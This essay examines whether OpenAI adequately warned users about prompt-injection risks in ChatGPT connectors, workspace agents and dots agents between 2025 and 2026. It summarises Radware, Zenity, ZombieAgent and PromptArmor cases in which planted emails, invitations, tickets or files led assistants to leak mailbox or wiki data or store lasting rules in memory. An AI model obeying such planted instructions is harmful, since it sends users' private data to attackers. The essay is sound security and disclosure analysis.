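In 2026 OpenAI also gave its agents more to do without supervision. Workspace agents, for Enterprise and Edu customers, run in the cloud on a schedule or when another system starts them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (29 April 2026) suggests that administrators turn on the connectors builders need, with Gmail, Calendar and Google Drive among its examples. On a help page for the same product (copy of 20 June 2026), OpenAI proposed using agents to process vendor requests, so the agents would read text written by outsiders.

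By default, a person has to approve any action that changes data, but the agent's builder can change that default. Builders can also limit the values an agent may send to a connector. The logs include each call to a connector. When an agent answers in Slack, the workplace chat service, it generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent or its builder, since Slack can't pause for each person to sign in. Planted text that reached such an agent could therefore make it use the builder's access.

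OpenAI wrote the overview for security and legal staff, and it covers approvals, logging and cost, but not prompt injection. For more detail, it refers readers to the connector whitepaper, which discussed prompt injection by June at the latest.

OpenAI introduced a personal version, called dots, on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser that can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working after the user closes the chat. Dots went first to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise users in eligible markets. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported in November that Business Standard customers were also getting them. By early December, OpenAI was rolling dots out to all Plus subscribers and, for the first time, to eligible plans in the EEA, Switzerland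 and the UK, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered them. In June 2025, by contrast, it does not appear to have revised the deep research system card to cover the Gmail connector.

OpenAI's Dots agents can work with email and calendars, and they ask for confirmation before important actions such as purchases, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*. The site also reports that OpenAI turned Dots on by default for Enterprise. The confirmations help prevent an agent from buying or sending something on an attacker's orders. They would not necessarily stop it from reading a planted email, which it may do while the user is asleep. The 2025 attacks on mailboxes began with such emails.

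Clearing up after an attack may also be harder. Engadget reports that users can't currently delete individual memories from a dot, only the whole dot. If planted text left lasting rules in a dot, as Radware's did in ChatGPT's memory, the user would have to delete the dot to remove them.

It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode covers dots. OpenAI's help page of 31 October, a month after the launch, listed agent mode among the disabled features but did not mention dots or workspace agents.

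OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so people can forward a conversation to them or copy them in. Engadget does not report who will be able to write to those addresses. If strangers can, an attacker will no longer need to reach the user's inbox.

OpenAI describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" in the change log of the Astra system card. Its standing explainer mentioned neither dots nor Lockdown Mode in the copy of 28 November 2026. The explainer still advised people to give an agent specific tasks and not "wide latitude" to follow instructions from places such as emails.

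## Should the launch pages have said more?

When OpenAI opened Gmail to ordinary chats on 12 August 2025, it had known for almost eight weeks that an attacker could use an email to steal data from a connected mailbox. It should have warned users that day, and it could have done so without helping attackers. The case for a warning at the June launch is weaker. OpenAI knew the general risk then, but there is no sign that it had a report of a working attack on a connector.

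### What OpenAI knew on each date

Radware reported its email attack on 18 June, 14 days after OpenAI added Gmail to deep research and 55 days before it added Gmail to chat. Zenity presented its document attack on 6 August, six days before the Gmail chat release. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) also gives 6 August as the date of the Zenity attack. Large organisations got Gmail in chat 22 days after Zenity's talk, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*.

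| Date (2025) | What OpenAI knew by then | What it released next, without stating this risk in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Its own system cards named email as a source of planted instructions and data theft as a risk in deep research | Gmail, Calendar and Drive in deep research |
| 19 June | Radware's report of data theft through deep research and Gmail | Drive in chat for Pro users (24 June) |
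| 17 July | Its own warning that attackers could take connector data through ChatGPT agent | More connectors in chat (24 July and 11 August) |
| 6 August | Zenity's demonstration with Google Drive | Gmail, Calendar and Contacts in chat (12 to 28 August) |
| 18 September | Radware's public account of its attack | General availability of connectors (25 September) |
| 30 September | Radware's second report, on ZombieAgent | Slack connector (13 October), company knowledge (23 October) |

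Company knowledge lets ChatGPT draw on all of an organisation's connected tools to answer a single question. OpenAI said in the release note that ChatGPT "only has access to what each user is already authorized to view". It had given the same assurance since June, and by October it had received three reports of attacks that worked entirely within the user's permissions.

The people who wrote the 24 June release notes may not have seen Radware's confidential report, which could excuse what they left out. It is a poor excuse by August, because OpenAI had by then published its warning about connectors and ChatGPT agent on its website.

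### Six things a reader needed

Someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox needs to know:

1. The threat: text that ChatGPT reads can contain instructions from somebody else.
2. The exposed sources: which connected services outsiders can write to.
3. The route out: how private data could reach an attacker.
4. The default: whether ChatGPT opens the source without being asked.
5. The controls: how to limit or stop this.
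6. The remaining risk: OpenAI's safeguards can fail.

The table applies this test to the release notes of June and August 2025, including those for Enterprise and Edu, and to the administrators' page as it stood on 12 November 2026. No full copy of the August help page survives, so the table uses the December 2025 mirror instead. "Partly" means that OpenAI gave the information only for some customers, or only for normal use.

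| | June 2025 notes | August 2025 notes | Help page, December 2025 | Administrators' page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exposed sources | No | No | No | No |
| Route out | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Default | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controls | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining risk | No | No | No | Yes |

The December page is an imperfect substitute, but some of its text probably dates from the summer. Salesforce Ben, a trade site for Salesforce users, quoted OpenAI's statement about training on connector data in an undated article that still uses the old plan name "Team".

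In August, OpenAI did best at disclosing the default, because automatic use was the feature it was promoting. On 28 August, the day Gmail became available in Enterprise and Edu chats, OpenAI also let administrators on those plans assign connectors to particular roles. The December 2025 university guide, which described access as all or nothing, was therefore probably out of date. Plus and Pro users got no comparable help, since the notes didn't explain how to turn automatic use off.

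The six points are not equally important, because a reader who does not know about the threat has little reason to use the controls, such as the switch for automatic use that the December page described.

By November 2026 OpenAI met four of the six points for administrators. It still did not explain which sources outsiders can write to, though *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the security company PromptArmor, does so in a line or so per service. For email it lists messages, subject lines and attachments from any external sender; for calendars, the titles, descriptions and locations of invitations; and for documents, files shared from outside and comments by external collaborators.

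Ordinary users still got less information. On its general help page (copy of 23 October 2026), OpenAI described normal data sharing in some detail. For example, it said that the Canva design app, when making a flyer, might learn from ChatGPT's memory that the user has a dog-walking business. It also said that apps may see a user's IP address and approximate location, and warned that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk because actions may run without confirmation. But it did not mention that a stranger's text could set off those actions. Given the detail elsewhere on the page, lack of space is not a convincing explanation for this omission.

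### The critics' case

The researchers who attacked the connectors wrote mostly about ChatGPT's design and less about what OpenAI should have told people, but their findings support fuller disclosure.

Willison's three conditions for data theft describe a combination of features, so a product can be vulnerable before anyone finds a particular flaw in it. PromptArmor, which builds on his framework, says most AI assistants meet one or two of the conditions before the user connects anything. Web browsing alone can meet two. Someone who considers the Gmail connector on its own sees a tool that only reads email, and may overlook that the assistant can also browse the web.

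In PromptArmor's example with two connectors, a company lets its assistant read an internal wiki and reply to customer support tickets. A customer files a ticket with planted instructions, and the assistant copies a confidential wiki article into its reply. Each connector seems reasonable by itself, and separate release notes would not reveal the problem. The assistant's developer is in the best position to explain what the connectors can do together.

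Bargury's distrust of "soft" boundaries leads to a similar conclusion. If training and filters only make an attack less likely to succeed, users need to know that some risk remains. Server-side leaks may be the strongest reason to tell users beforehand, because a customer who can't detect the attack can only decide in advance how much data to expose, and that decision depends on what the supplier has disclosed.

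BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data* is blunter and accuses AI vendors of "racing to push out products with very limited controls". That is too sweeping a charge against OpenAI, which gave Enterprise administrators several controls. The article's advice is better. It recommends giving each connector as little access as possible, turning off Memory if nobody needs it, and having a person review what an agent does in the user's name. OpenAI could have offered most of this advice in August 2025 without describing any attack.

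Like Zenity and Radware, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in customers' worries, and its wiki example is hypothetical.

### One flaw and a class of flaws

OpenAI's strongest defence is that it should not publish an unfixed flaw. Between 18 June and early August, a note explaining that deep research could be made to send mailbox data to an outside server would have put more mailboxes at risk. Radware also kept quiet until the flaw was fixed. This defence is valid, but it only justifies withholding the details of one flaw.

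Disclosing a class of risk is different, because it doesn't tell attackers where a product is weak. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and OpenAI had discussed data theft through deep research in February 2025. A notice on 12 August that covered all six points could have read:

*Emails, invitations and shared files can contain instructions written by strangers, and ChatGPT may follow them. If it does, it could pass information from your accounts to someone else, for example through a web request. Once you connect Gmail and Calendar, ChatGPT can open them without asking. You can turn this off in Settings, or disconnect them when you don't need them. Our safeguards lower this risk but do not remove it.*

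An attacker would learn nothing from such a warning. OpenAI had published a more specific one about ChatGPT agent four weeks earlier, so it evidently did not consider this kind of statement dangerous.

Another defence is that OpenAI fixed the first flaw Radware found before Gmail reached chat. Radware dates the fix only to "early August", but nothing contradicts that order, and OpenAI had no reason to warn chat users on 12 August about a flaw it had already fixed. The fix didn't rule out similar attacks, though. If the rule on web addresses that ZombieAgent later got around was already in place on 12 August, the same workaround would probably have worked then, although nobody is known to have tried it before September.

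People who had used deep research with Gmail since 4 June were also exposed for about two months before the fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have told them afterwards. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once a flaw is fixed. A short notice with dates would have let a company search its mailboxes for suspicious messages from that period. Cloud companies often say nothing after such a repair because customers have no update to install. Radware published the information on 18 September, about six weeks after the fix. The delay probably did little harm, as there is no good evidence that criminals had used the attack.

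### Was it enough that the risk was public?

OpenAI could also argue that it had already disclosed the general risk in its system cards and the announcement of ChatGPT agent. This argument is fair in the case of a bank with a security department, because its staff could be expected to read a system card before connecting thousands of mailboxes, and Enterprise connectors were off until an administrator enabled them.

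That argument is much less persuasive for a Plus subscriber or a ten-person company on the Team plan. They would have had to find a warning about a different feature and work out that it also applied to theirs. A link from the Gmail release note to the July warning would have solved most of this problem.

Tom's Hardware made a related point about Miyamura's attack, that "nothing happens" unless the user first connects Gmail and Calendar. Connecting them was the user's choice, but a user could agree to let ChatGPT read the mailbox without realising that people who write to that mailbox might influence ChatGPT.

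The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI displayed on the connection screen in August 2025, since no dated copy of it has turned up. In November OpenAI wrote that it explains possible risks when people connect ChatGPT to other apps. If the screen already included a clear warning about planted instructions in August, the missing sentence in the release notes would matter far less, because users would have read about the danger as they decided whether to connect.

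Some customers had an IT department to explain what the launch pages left out. Carnegie Mellon University's checklist shows that a short warning for non-specialists was possible, though not whether anyone followed it. Most small businesses have no such department to write one.

### Would a warning have changed anything?

People ignore many warnings. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory study, and 97% fell for at least one. When the browser interrupted them with an active warning, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which did not force them to make a choice.

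Permission screens do little better. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Google's consent screen for Gmail depends on similar attention from users, although Android has since changed how it requests permissions.

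A much larger study is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Most malware and phishing warnings stopped people, with users clicking through about a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. For warnings about a site's encrypted connection, the rate was 70.2% in Chrome and about a third in Firefox. Differences between the browsers' users may explain part of that gap, but the design of the warning probably matters a great deal.

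All three studies are older than AI assistants, and a warning about connectors would probably have a smaller effect. Someone who sees a phishing warning can leave the page and lose nothing, but someone warned about a connected inbox has to give up a useful summary to avoid a danger that may never arise. A sentence in a release note is also even easier to miss than the passive browser warning that almost everyone ignored.

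So the objection is partly right. A line in the August release note would probably have changed the behaviour of few Plus users. It could have mattered more to administrators, who can each change a setting for a whole company. It would also have reached people who don't read release notes, since journalists repeat what OpenAI publishes. Salesforce Ben, for example, repeated the statement about training and advised users on the cheaper plans to be careful with their data.

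OpenAI has used more forceful warnings elsewhere. According to the November 2026 copy of OpenAI's page for administrators, those who enable a connector in a healthcare workspace may have to select "I understand and accept these risks" before continuing. That warning concerns patient data, but the same design would suit a warning about planted instructions. From 16 October 2025, OpenAI also let Enterprise and Edu workspaces show staff a recurring reminder of the workspace's AI policies, so it had a way to show users a message repeatedly.

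If warnings do change little, that is also a reason not to rely on users to protect themselves, as OpenAI did in July when it told them to disable connectors they did not need. A safer default protects even users who don't read the warnings. OpenAI could have left automatic use of Gmail off until the user turned it on, as it did in September for Pulse's background reading. Users would have lost some convenience, but ChatGPT would have read fewer inboxes without being asked.
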